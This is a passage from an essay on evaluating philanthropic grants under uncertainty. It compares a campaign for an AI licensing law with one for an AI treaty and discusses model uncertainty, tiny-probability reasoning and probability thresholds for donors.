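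Coverage Critic objects that funders rarely have the data to choose these weights, because nobody has measured the effects of most philanthropic programmes. If so, the remedy just moves the guesswork into the weights. This objection is weaker for legislation than for many speculative causes, since we have records of how often bills pass and how long policies last, but it is stronger for AI treaties, which have almost no precedents.

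The essay recommends checking whether an option looks good under several models. The curve gave a gain of 0.5 points for licensing, while Kang's estimates for energy lobbying range from 0.05 to 1.2. Using that range and keeping the other figures unchanged, licensing would be worth between 0.0003 and 0.007 points of risk, so it could rank first or last. The funder is therefore almost as uncertain about the licensing law as about the treaty.

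### Small chances of enormous gains

Founders Pledge also warns that if the future is astronomically valuable, almost any project can look worthwhile, however unlikely it is to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk could be worth more than saving a billion lives. On that view, someone could justify an expensive campaign by claiming it had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, and nobody could show that the claim was wrong.

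The case for the licensing grant doesn't depend on odds like these or on counting future generations. The grant has a 1 in 200 chance of deciding whether the law passes and about a 1 in 33,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At Coefficient Giving's standard, $10 million has to buy about 200,000 years of healthy life. If each death means losing 40 such years, the grant would meet that standard if the catastrophe would kill at least 170 million people, about 2 per cent of the world's population.

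Some people prefer to ignore probabilities below a fixed limit, such as one in a million. That rule gives odd results when many people share the cost. If 1,000 donors each gave $10,000 to the licensing campaign, each would have about a 1 in 33 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Under the rule, they would all have to ignore that chance, but a single donor who gave the whole $10 million would have a chance above the limit.

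The objection has more force against the treaty. The treaty beat licensing when its three possible values were equally likely, but 90 per cent of its expected value came from the most optimistic case, which no evidence supports. A funder can test for this by removing that case and ranking the options again. The treaty's average gain in the chance of adoption then falls to 0.0275 points and its expected cut in risk to 0.0009, moving it from first place to last. Before paying for such a campaign, the funder should look for evidence that the governments the treaty needs would agree to join.
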